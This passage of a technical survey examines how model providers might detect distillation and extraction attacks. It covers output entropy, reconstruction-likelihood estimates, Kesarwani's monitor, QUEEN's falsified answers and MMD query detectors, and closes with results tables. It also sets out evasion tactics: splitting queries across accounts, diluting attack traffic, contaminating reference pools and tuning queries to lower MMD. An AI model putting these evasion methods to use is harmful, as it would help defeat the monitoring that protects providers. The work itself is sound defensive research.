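
Dziedzic and colleagues also tested the active-learning argument directly, by having the thief choose the pictures the student was least certain about. On the small datasets, the teacher's entropy grew at about the same rate as with random pictures. On ImageNet, the two methods were easy to tell apart. On a dataset of clothing pictures, choosing by entropy produced less entropy in the teacher than choosing at random. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the entropy the thief estimated with the student and the entropy the provider measured on the teacher.

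Results for individual queries are less encouraging. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) compared its own detector of KnockoffNets queries with two existing methods that use a classifier's output probabilities to identify unfamiliar pictures. Those two methods did poorly, according to *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021). One likely reason is that classifiers can be overconfident and give an unfamiliar picture a wrong label with high probability. Another is that the difference in output probabilities may be too small to identify one query, though it can still show up in a total over thousands. Atli and colleagues' detector, a separate classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar pictures, caught up to 99% of the attack queries. They concede that neither it nor any other existing detector applies once the thief has pictures from the same source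 as the teacher's training data.

HODA uses a related signal, the difficulty of a query. The provider saves versions of the classifier from different stages of its training and records the stage at which a picture's label reaches its final value, which happens early for easy pictures. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that attackers without the right data sent very few easy pictures, and that HODA could identify these attackers with a high success rate from 100 queries. They also did not test attackers who had the right kind of data. For a large language model, the provider would have to run every query through several saved versions and decide what it means for a long answer to "settle".

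### Confident answers can be worth more

There are arguments for using output entropy to detect extraction from language models, but a limited search of research preprints found no study that tests it. Liu and colleagues' baselines include pseudo-class energy but not the teacher's output entropy, and the session-level defences that Diao and colleagues survey monitor queries.

There is also a good argument that distillation would lower entropy. A distiller who collects worked solutions wants them to be correct, and language models tend to be less consistent when they are wrong. Kuhn and colleagues generated ten answers to each of thousands of trivia questions. The ten answers to a question had 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. A distiller who chooses problems that the teacher solves reliably would therefore get outputs with low semantic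 entropy.

A distiller may instead send very hard problems, ask for many solutions to each and keep only those whose results agree. The training set would then contain mostly confident answers, but the provider would also have a record of the discarded ones, so the session would have high entropy. Collecting correct solutions can therefore produce sessions with unusually high or unusually low entropy. Using the teacher as a grader might also produce low entropy, because the output can be a single number and the grade may be obvious.

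Output entropy also varies widely among honest customers. A mathematician working on an unsolved problem may get uncertain outputs all day. So may a novelist who asks for twenty opening lines, since many continuations would be acceptable. The accounting firm that extracts dates from invoices would get outputs with almost no entropy. As with query diversity, the provider would need to know what is normal for that kind of work, but for entropy it would also need to know what is normal for problems of that difficulty.

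### Temperature, length, language and fine-tuning

Customers can often set the temperature $\tau$, which controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens. The model gives each token $v$ a raw score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities by

$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature $\tau = 1$, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At $\tau = 2$ the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. At $\tau = 0.5$ it falls to about 0.10 bits, so the customer can change the entropy eightfold without changing the query. The provider can partly correct for this by always computing entropy at $\tau = 1$, whatever temperature the customer chose. The correction is only partial because a high temperature also makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, which changes the context for every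 later token.

Semantic entropy also depends on temperature. Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures made answers more varied but less accurate, and that semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. A provider who calculates semantic entropy from recorded answers has to accept whatever temperature the customer used.

An answer's total entropy depends heavily on its length. At 0.5 bits per token, a 10-token answer has 5 bits and a 1,000-token answer has 500. Distillers who want full reasoning will tend to get long answers, but so will customers who ask for reports or computer programs. Dividing by length removes this effect only if uncertainty per token doesn't depend on length, which Kuhn and colleagues caution is only sometimes approximately true. The average can also hide a few very uncertain tokens. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token proof have 2 bits each and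 the rest have 0.05, the average is only 0.09 bits, although those 20 tokens may be the ones that determine the proof's method.

Long answers are also difficult for semantic entropy, because two of them may agree on some points and differ on others. For short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had to split each text into factual claims, generate questions that each claim could answer, and have the model generate new answers to those questions. Doing this for every long answer in a session would take far more computation than generating ten short answers.

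A session's language can raise or lower its entropy. Models usually split words from less common languages into more tokens. Once the model has written the first part of a word, the rest may be nearly certain, which lowers the average entropy per token. But a model trained on little text in a language may also spread its probability over more possible tokens, which raises the average. Semantic entropy also requires a model to group the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used one fine-tuned on English sentence pairs, so a provider would have to check that it also recognises paraphrases in Thai or Swahili.

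Finally, the normal level of entropy can change when the provider updates the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well. Both tend to concentrate probability on fewer continuations and so reduce entropy. If the provider kept the old baseline after such an update, ordinary sessions would appear to have unusually low entropy. Recomputing the baseline would fix that, but if most outputs now have entropy close to zero, entropy can differ less between distillers and honest customers.

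## Can a provider estimate how much of its model a session would let someone rebuild?

Diversity and entropy are indirect signs of distillation. A provider can also try to measure the possible damage directly, by training a student model on a session's answers and checking how closely it resembles the teacher. If a weak student becomes a good copy, the session deserves attention whatever its Vendi score. A distiller who hides useful queries among thousands of ordinary ones changes the session's average diversity, but a student can still learn from the useful answers.

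The full calculation has four steps:

1. The provider chooses a stand-in student, such as a small open model, and a set of test queries that do not appear in the session.
2. It measures how often the student and the teacher agree on the test queries.
3. It trains the student on the session's answers and measures agreement again. The difference is the gain.
4. It repeats this with other students and training settings, and estimates the probability that agreement reaches a chosen level.

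For test queries $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the agreement of a student $s$ with the teacher $T$ is

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[s(x_k) \text{ agrees with } T(x_k)\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. Let $s_D$ be the same student after training on session $D$. The gain is $A(s_D) - A(s)$, and the reconstruction likelihood is

$$R(D) = \sum_{s} w_s \Pr\left(A(s_D) \ge \tau\right),$$

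where $\tau$ is the chosen level and $w_s$ is the provider's estimate of the probability that a distiller would start from student $s$. For a single student, requiring an agreement of $\tau$ is the same as requiring a gain of $\tau - A(s)$.

Suppose a session contains 5,000 worked solutions to programming problems and the provider sets $\tau$ at 70%. The provider trains each of three stand-in students ten times. The numbers in the table are invented.

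| Student's parameters | Weight $w_s$ | Agreement before | Average agreement after | Runs that reach 70% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 22% | 41% | 0 of 10 |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 48% | 69% | 4 of 10 |
| 30 billion | 0.2 | 63% | 78% | 10 of 10 |

The reconstruction likelihood is $0.3 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4$. If the provider thought a large student more likely and changed the weights to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the same session would score 0.6. The largest student gains the least but always reaches 70%, because it started only seven points short. The provider should therefore look at the gain as well as the final agreement. It also needs a large test. With 200 test queries, an agreement of 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the provider could not tell 69% from 70%.

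Some of the gain may not come from this particular teacher, because training on almost any tidy set of answers shows a student what format to use. A stricter comparison would train a second copy of the student on the same number of answers from a freely available model and count only the difference between the two copies.

### What counts as agreement

Two classifiers agree on an input if they choose the same category, but for text the provider has to decide what counts as agreement. Liang and colleagues define fidelity as the student's score on a test divided by the teacher's score. This is easy to compute when the test has reference answers, but it compares the models' scores rather than their answers. If two models each get 80% of the questions right and have no wrong questions in common, the fidelity is 100% even though they disagree on 40% of the questions.

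Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, show how far the choice of measure can change the result. They used six published methods to train an 8-billion-parameter student on 1,000 answers from a 70-billion-parameter teacher. Two of the methods, Model Leeching and QEDKS, produced students with similar average accuracy on six tests (61.1% and 59.1%). But on a scale of similarity to the teacher's wording, where unrelated sentences score about 0, the Model Leeching student scored 0.07 and the QEDKS student scored 0.35. Model Leeching keeps only the part of each response that contains the answer, so its student learned to solve the tasks without learning to write like the teacher. A provider that measured only similarity of wording would have concluded that Model Leeching had extracted little.

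Similar terms also describe a different risk, that a model will repeat passages from its own training data. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023), for example, reports an "exact extraction rate", which is how often a model given the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data produces the next 50 exactly. A high rate is a problem for privacy and copyright. The rate is little use for judging distillation risk, since a student can learn to solve equations from a teacher that never repeats a sentence it has read.

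### Kesarwani's extraction monitor

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much each user has learned about a model. It protects decision trees, which are classifiers that apply a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is above 40,000, until they reach an endpoint, or leaf, that gives the category. These models are small enough that the monitor can train a stand-in student model for every user.

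In the first version, the monitor fits its own tree to a user's queries and the answers the user received. The owner supplies a validation set $S$ of examples with known categories. Each example follows the tree's questions to one of the leaves, and the monitor computes

$$IG(S, \text{tree}) = H(S) - \sum_{l} \frac{|S_l|}{|S|} H(S_l),$$

where $S_l$ is the set of examples that end at leaf $l$ and $H$ is the entropy of the categories in a set. This information gain is high if the tree sorts the examples into leaves that each contain mostly one category. The extraction status is the information gain of the user's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree, and the monitor warns the owner when the status passes a threshold.

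Suppose the validation set holds 50 approved and 50 refused loan applications, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly. The user's tree sorts them into two leaves of 50, each with 45 of one kind and 5 of the other. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the extraction status is 53%, although the user's tree classifies 90% of the applications correctly. The status usually rises as the copy improves, but it is neither the copy's accuracy nor the probability of a successful copy, so an owner who waited for a status of 90% before acting would act too late.

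The second version measures coverage without training a model. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of every feature in the user's queries. These ranges form a box, and the monitor computes how much of the leaf's volume the box fills. If a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, and the user's queries range over ages 30 to 50 and incomes from 20,000 to 80,000, the box fills $\frac{20 \times 60}{40 \times 100}$, or 30%, of the leaf. The monitor adds up the box volumes within each category, divides the sum by the category's total volume, and weights the result by the category's frequency in the training data.

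This method uses far fewer computing resources because the monitor can discard the queries and keep only the ranges, but its estimates are crude. It counts a leaf as fully covered after two queries at opposite corners, although those queries may reveal nothing about where the leaf ends. With many features, it can instead underestimate what a user has learned. A user who has covered 90% of the range of each of 14 features has covered only $0.9^{14}$, or 23%, of the volume. The method also needs numerical features, because volume is not defined for categories such as job titles.

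Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial machine-learning service. The trees predicted a US state from tax records, a person's happiness from survey answers, whether Gmail would mark an email as important, and how people like their steak. The simulated attackers sent either random inputs or the queries of an earlier path-finding attack, which searches for the rule behind each leaf in turn. Against the path-finding attack, information gain at first overestimated what the attacker knew, because the monitor's tree also learned from unfinished searches, while the attacker recorded only the rules of leaves it had finished exploring. The estimate improved as queries accumulated. Coverage followed the accuracy of the attackers' copies more closely from the start.

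The coverage status also depended on whose queries the monitor combined. When ten users ran the path-finding attack on one tree, 1,000 queries gave a single user a status of 28%, but the best-informed group of three reached 51% and a group of five reached 69%. All the simulated users were attackers, so the experiments don't show how high an honest customer's status would rise over a year of normal use.

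Later work tried to avoid training a tree for each user. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) describes a monitor that measures how strongly a user's queries correlate with the owner's training data and estimates what share of the information in each category has leaked. This works for any kind of classifier. But for a language model, the provider would have to compare queries with an enormous body of training text, and a match with public text may not mean that anything secret has leaked.

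### QUEEN: falsifying answers after a threshold

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also estimates what a user has learned, but acts on the estimate automatically. It protects image classifiers that return a probability for every category. It adds up the sensitivity of a user's queries in each category and, once a category's total is too high, returns false probabilities that make a student model trained on them worse.

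Before the classifier goes online, QUEEN trains a small network that places every training picture on a two-dimensional map, with pictures of the same category close together. For each category $y$ it computes the centre $c_y$ and the average distance $\bar d_y$ of the pictures from that centre. Chen and colleagues had found that pictures near the centre of a category were better training material than those at the edge. They therefore give a query at position $z$ the sensitivity

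$$q(z) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{\lVert z - c_y\rVert - \bar d_y}{\bar d_y}\right),$$

where erfc, the complementary error function, falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its argument rises. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at a distance of $\bar d_y$, beyond which QUEEN stops counting. The cumulative sensitivity of a category is

$$Q_y = \frac{r^2}{\bar d_y^{\,2}} \sum_{z} q(z)^2.$$

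Each query covers a small disc of radius at most $r$, and $Q_y$ is roughly the share of the category's central area that the discs cover. QUEEN skips a query that lies within $r$ of an earlier one, so repeating a picture doesn't increase $Q_y$. If $r$ were a hundredth of $\bar d_y$, a user would reach the threshold of 0.2 after about 2,400 queries near the centre or 8,000 near the edge.

To falsify its answers, QUEEN needs to guess what the thief's student currently believes. It trains several stand-in students in advance on parts of the training data and averages their outputs. If $p$ is the teacher's list of probabilities and $\hat p$ is this average, QUEEN returns

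$$\tilde p = 2\hat p - p.$$

In ordinary training, the student's scores move in the direction of the target minus the student's current output. With the true target, $p$, that direction is $p - \hat p$. QUEEN's false target, $2\hat p - p$, reverses it, because $(2\hat p - p) - \hat p = -(p - \hat p)$. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.6, QUEEN returns 0.5, and the student moves away from the teacher's 0.7. When the formula produces a negative probability, QUEEN substitutes a valid list that points in nearly the same direction. For pictures outside the central area, QUEEN instead shifts the probabilities towards an unrelated category without changing the most likely category, whatever the user's total.

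The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table shows the accuracy of student models trained with the KnockoffNets attack and 50,000 queries.

| What the thief does with the probabilities | No defence | QUEEN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trains on them as they are | 87.4% | 10.0% |
| Keeps only the most likely category | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Trains a network to undo the changes (D-DAE+) | 87.4% | 50.2% |
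| Estimates the original probabilities statistically (pBayes) | 87.4% | 84.2% |

An attacker who used the probabilities as given got a student no better than guessing, but with the pBayes method the student lost only about three percentage points of accuracy. The teacher's own accuracy fell by nearly as much, from 92.7% to 90.0%. QUEEN ran quickly, taking about 94 seconds to train ten stand-in students for CIFAR-10 and about four seconds to process 1,000 queries.

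The second row is the most relevant to language models because text, like a single category, does not show the model's probabilities. QUEEN barely hindered the thief who used only the chosen category. Text also has no fixed categories whose centres a provider could compute. The sensitivity total might still be useful as an alarm, but Chen and colleagues report the harm to honest users only as lost accuracy and do not say how many would cross the threshold.

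They do offer a formula that links the threshold to learning. Under this formula, a provider that wants to keep a student's error above $\varepsilon$ should answer at most $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ sensitive queries honestly, where $\delta$ is a permitted probability of failure. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 184 queries. It has the form of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that gives a number of examples large enough to estimate an error rate reliably. A student may well learn from fewer, so the formula is weak support for any particular threshold.

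### How many answers a student needs

A simpler alarm that counted a customer's queries and ignored their content would work only if copying a skill took a predictable number of answers. In experiments on language models, that number has ranged from 16 to hundreds of thousands.

The lowest figure comes from Liang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student, a Llama 3 model trained on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. They used LoRD, a method in which the student generates candidate answers and the method uses the teacher's answer to help choose which ones to reinforce. Sixteen queries raised the student's BLEU-4 score on Czech-to-English translation from 0.105 to 0.249, against 0.313 for the teacher. BLEU-4 measures overlap with a reference translation in sequences of up to four words. On questions about everyday physics, 64 queries raised accuracy from 62.2% to 78.5%, against 82.8% for the teacher.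 Further queries brought only slight improvements.

Sixteen sentences cannot teach anyone Czech. The student had probably learned a good deal of it already and needed the examples mainly to see what kind of output to produce. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, separates this case, which he calls elicitation, from real extraction of a skill the student lacks. He trained small models on mathematics answers and tested them on grade-school word problems. A model that already had the skill gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. A weaker model, which began at 3.5%, kept improving:

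| Queries | Gain of the weaker model |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points |

These results come from one weak student, one test and two runs, with answers from existing datasets rather than a live teacher. But they suggest that a session of 100 queries can produce a large gain without revealing much that is special about the teacher. Prompts that looked like ordinary chat worked just as well for the model that already had the skill. The stricter comparison, with a student trained on another model's answers, would matter most in this case.

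Training a model to reason can also take surprisingly few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions and used a Gemini model to write the reasoning and solution for each. They discarded faulty entries and every question that either of two open models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors. The table compares the resulting model with other open models of the same size trained on larger sets.

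| Model | Reasoning examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | none | 26.7% |
| s1, trained on the Gemini examples | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled r1 model | 800,000 | 72.6% |

AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, and the 2024 test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The larger training sets also came from other teacher models. Even so, the difference between 26.7% and 50.0% is seven problems, and the same student model improved from 84.0% to 92.6% on a separate set of 500 competition problems. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0% on AIME.

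The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000. When Muennighoff and colleagues took 1,000 examples at random, or chose them only for length or only for diversity, the AIME score was about 30% lower on average. Two sessions of 1,000 hard questions could therefore let someone rebuild very different amounts of a provider's model. The selected examples worked even though only 53.6% of their solutions were correct, which weakens the argument that someone distilling reasoning must prefer problems the teacher solves reliably.

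More data can make a copy worse. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained students on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers drawn mostly from general chat. With plain supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy hardly changed, at 60.7%, 61.1% and 60.5%. Similarity to the teacher's wording fell from 0.34 with 100 answers to 0.14 with 10,000, while the share of repeated four-word sequences in the student's text rose from 12% to 46%. This much repetition suggests that training damaged the student's writing, which a more careful distiller might have avoided. With Model Leeching, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.3%. The student was already a capable chat model, so it may have had little to learn from general questions.

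### Cheaper estimates for text

Training students on every session would be expensive, but a provider can estimate how surprising the answers would be to a student without training it. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gave to the whole answer $y$, which the provider can record, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a small stand-in model gives to the same text. For a session of $n$ queries, the average difference is

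$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log_2 P(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 Q(y_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the small model gives it 0.3, that answer contributes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. When the teacher samples its answers from $P$, $\Delta$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the training loss that a student can reduce. Using $Q$ alone would be simpler but would also give a high score to answers that are merely unpredictable, such as a list of random names.

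The computation requires a small model to process each answer once. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about a third as much computing as one pass of training, and it needs no repeated runs or later test. The main weakness of $\Delta$ is that it scores each answer separately. A thousand copies of a surprising answer have the same average as a thousand different answers that are equally surprising, although the student learns far more from the second set. The provider could remove duplicates, or could train the small model on each answer just after scoring it, so that repeated material would soon stop counting.

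An answer can also be surprising without teaching anything general. The opening hours of 5,000 restaurants would have a high $\Delta$ if the small model didn't know them, but memorising them would not help a student work out the hours of any other restaurant. Only a held-out test can show whether the student has learned a skill. The experiments by Liang, Muennighoff, Khilar, Liu, Zhao and their colleagues trained students in full but did not check whether a score like $\Delta$ would have predicted the gains, so its value for detection is unproven.

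The provider could also make an estimate with little compute by copying the filter that Muennighoff and colleagues used. It would give a small open model a sample of the session's queries and count how many the model fails. If the small model fails almost all of them, the customer is collecting the kind of answers a student model could learn from. But people usually pay for an expensive model because cheaper ones can't do the work, so the failure rate would be high for many honest customers too.

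### The unknown student and the cost of training

Every version of the estimate assumes that the stand-in student learns roughly as the distiller's would. Kesarwani and colleagues' early overestimates show that this assumption can fail even for decision trees. With language models, the provider also doesn't know which training method the distiller will use. Liang and colleagues found that one method, LoRD, beat plain fine-tuning on most of their tasks. But when Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 answers with another teacher and student, LoRD had the lower average accuracy, 57.4% against 61.1%. A provider that had tested only one of these methods could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the distiller's student would learn.

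How much a session helps a distiller also depends on what other data the distiller has. In Khilar's experiment, the first 1,000 answers raised the weaker student's score by 7.5 points, but between 3,000 and 10,000 answers, each additional 1,000 raised it by only about 0.8. The same session could therefore be a large loss to the provider if the distiller had no other data, but a trivial one if the distiller had already bought a similar dataset. The provider could include public datasets in the stand-in's training, but not private ones. It also can't count answers sent to accounts it hasn't linked. QUEEN keeps separate totals for each user, so a distiller can get around it by splitting queries among many accounts, as Diao and colleagues point out.

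The computing required limits how often a provider could run the full calculation. The s1 training run used about seven processor-hours for 1,000 examples. At that rate, training one such student for each of 10,000 sessions a day would keep about 2,900 processors busy around the clock, and repeated runs would require more. Smaller students would need less computing but might underestimate what a large one could learn. Training students is more practical for a few accounts the provider already suspects, or for deciding what the model should reveal, as when OpenAI compared students trained on full and on summarised reasoning.

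Reconstruction likelihood can also be high when nobody is training a student. The accounting firm's 50,000 invoices and extracted dates would probably train a small model to extract dates from invoices almost perfectly. A software company that has used a model for daily programming over several years may hold a training set as good as any distiller's. The provider can make the score less sensitive to easy tasks by testing only skills that freely available models lack. That would clear the accounting firm but not the software company, because its records could still train a good student.

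## How well do query-based detectors work in controlled tests?

Researchers have tested detectors that use only query text far more than they have tested output entropy or reconstruction likelihood on language models. In the broadest test, from June 2026, Liu and colleagues compared seven detectors on queries from published extraction attacks. Their own detector checks whether the queries in a traffic window are distributed like past legitimate queries, and doesn't compute query diversity, output entropy or reconstruction likelihood.

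### Comparing a window with past traffic

The detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for deciding whether two samples come from the same source. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the embeddings of the queries in one window and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ those in another. A function $k$, called a kernel, gives the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The estimate is

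$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

The result is the sum of the average similarities within each window, minus twice the average similarity between the windows. If both windows come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.50 within the windows but only 0.45 between them, the result is $0.60 + 0.50 - 0.90 = 0.20$.

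The kernel is $k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues set a base value of $\sigma$ from the typical distance between legitimate queries. They then average four kernels, with $\sigma$ at half, one, two and four times that value, so that the result depends less on any single choice of $\sigma$.

The provider needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold:

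1. The researchers put 80% of the legitimate queries in a benign reference pool and keep 20% for measuring false positives.
2. They draw 1,000 pairs of windows from the reference pool, compute the MMD of each pair, and place the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results.
3. The detector compares a new window of 1,500 queries with 20 windows from the reference pool, averages the 20 results, and flags the new window if the average is above the threshold.

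The measured false positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% expected from a threshold that 5% of the calibration results exceed. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each test result is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less. When the researchers used only one reference window in the third step, the false positive rate was 5.3%. With five windows, it was 0.3%.

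### Fourteen attacks and seven detectors

Liu and colleagues paired attack queries with legitimate ones in 14 combinations.

| Attack queries | Legitimate queries | Pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| Medical questions generated to extract a GPT model's knowledge | Medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations | 1 |
| Reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template (Model Leeching) | The original questions, from the SQuAD dataset | 1 |
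| Queries made from Wikipedia text (MeaeQ) | Hate-speech posts, news, and two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) | 4 |
| Random words or Wikipedia text (BERT-API) | SST-2, SQuAD, sentence pairs (MNLI) and yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 8 |

For each pair and each of three random seeds, the tests used 50 windows of legitimate traffic, 50 of pure attack traffic, and 50 at each of several mixtures of the two. The comparison also included six existing detectors, adapted to the same windows and embeddings. It used only CAP's coverage score, not its output distortion. DATE uses a small language model that learns to spot out-of-place words. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the average legitimate query, adjusting for how much legitimate queries normally vary in each direction. Pseudo-class energy groups legitimate queries into clusters and scores how well a new query fits them.

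| Detector | False positives | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | Pure attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| CAP's coverage score | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
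| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

*Share of windows flagged, averaged over 14 pairs*

MMD also caught every window in which a quarter or half of the queries were attacks. It had by far the lowest false positive rate, so its true positive rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other detectors. Mahalanobis distance, for example, caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries but raised many more false alarms.

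The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs. With news articles as the legitimate traffic, Mahalanobis distance caught 98.7% of the windows with 5% attack queries, at a false positive rate of 0.7%, while MMD caught only 28.0%. But on the medical pair, Mahalanobis distance had an average false positive rate of 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Flagging every legitimate window under one seed and none under the other two would produce these figures. A provider could find such instability before deployment by testing the detector on its own legitimate traffic.

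The original versions of the older detectors did worse. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of legitimate users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', so its alarms did not help identify attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of legitimate accounts and 15.0% of attackers' accounts. CAP's coverage score, used only as an alarm, had a false positive rate of 1.9% but caught 21.4% of attackers. DATE and Mahalanobis distance, applied to single queries, had AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.701, where random guessing gives 0.5.

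In these experiments, the adapted versions of CAP and SEAT come closest to testing semantic diversity, because coverage and the share of near-duplicate pairs both describe how the queries in a window are spread. They caught nearly all pure attack traffic, but only when they flagged unusually low values as well as unusually high ones.

| Detector | Flags one direction | Flags both directions |
|---|---:|---:|
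| SEAT | 33.9% (7.0%) | 78.2% (13.0%) |
| CAP's coverage score | 25.3% (6.6%) | 64.7% (12.6%) |
| DATE | 53.7% (4.0%) | 76.5% (4.0%) |

*Average share of attack windows flagged over five mixtures, with the false positive rate in brackets*

Some of the improvement for SEAT and CAP comes with nearly twice as many false alarms. PRADA gained 30.4 points. CAP's original premise was that attack queries cover an unusually large part of the embedding space. A rule that flagged only high coverage caught 28.6% of the pure attack windows, while one that flagged both unusually high and unusually low coverage caught all of them. This would happen if the attack queries were unusually broad in 4 of the 14 pairs and unusually narrow in the other 10.

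### Diluted attacks and contaminated pools

The definition of MMD explains why small shares of attack queries are so hard to detect. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the window and a fraction $c$ of the reference pool are attack queries. Apart from random variation,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window}, \text{pool}) = (\rho - c)^2 \, \mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{attack}, \text{legitimate}).$$

With a clean pool, the signal scales with the square of the share of attack queries, so a window with 5% attack queries produces only $0.05^2$, or one four-hundredth, of the signal of pure attack traffic. A larger window helps because the random variation shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for windows of $n$ queries. When Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of the pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows at 5% attack queries. At 10%, it caught 4.8% and 93.6%.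 By the same reasoning, if only 1% of traffic were attack queries, the provider would need a window of about 37,500 queries to get evidence as strong as 1,500 queries provide at 5%. A campaign that fills many windows also gives the provider many chances to catch it, though the experiments did not test accumulating evidence over successive windows.

The formula also explains the results when the researchers added attack queries to the reference pool, as would happen if a provider had unknowingly served a distiller.

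| Attack queries in the pool | Clean windows flagged | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The detector flagged about 60% of windows when the share of attack queries in the window and the pool differed by five percentage points, regardless of which had the larger share. When the shares were equal, it flagged almost no windows. If 5% of the pool were attack queries, the provider would therefore flag most of its clean traffic and miss almost all windows that contained 5% attack queries. The detector still easily caught pure attack traffic at every level of pool contamination.

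The threshold and the encoder mattered less. Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attack queries from 74.4% to 83.6% on the five pairs, and the false positive rate from 0.0% to 1.6%. With five different encoders, the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, while detection at 5% attack queries ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%. The computation is also fast, taking about 1.3 seconds per window in one timing test.

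Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid the detector. They used the MeaeQ attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the attacker penalized queries that raised the MMD, and the other chose queries closer to legitimate traffic.

| Attack | Detection at 5% attack queries | Student's accuracy | Student's agreement with teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
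| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty for raising MMD | 70.0% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Queries close to legitimate traffic | 78.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The detector caught all three versions every time once attack queries made up 10% or more of the window. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task, so the penalised attacker gave up about a third of the student's advantage over guessing for only a modest reduction in detection. But the test covered one attack on a two-category classifier, and Liu and colleagues caution that stronger attackers could choose from more queries or paraphrase them.

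### How much of the result is a difference of subject?

Many of the 14 pairs compare one public dataset with another, and a detector can tell Wikipedia text from film reviews without learning anything about extraction. The eight BERT-API pairs show how much this matters because they match each kind of legitimate traffic with two kinds of attack query.

| Legitimate queries | Attack with random words | Attack with Wikipedia text |
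|---|---:|---:|
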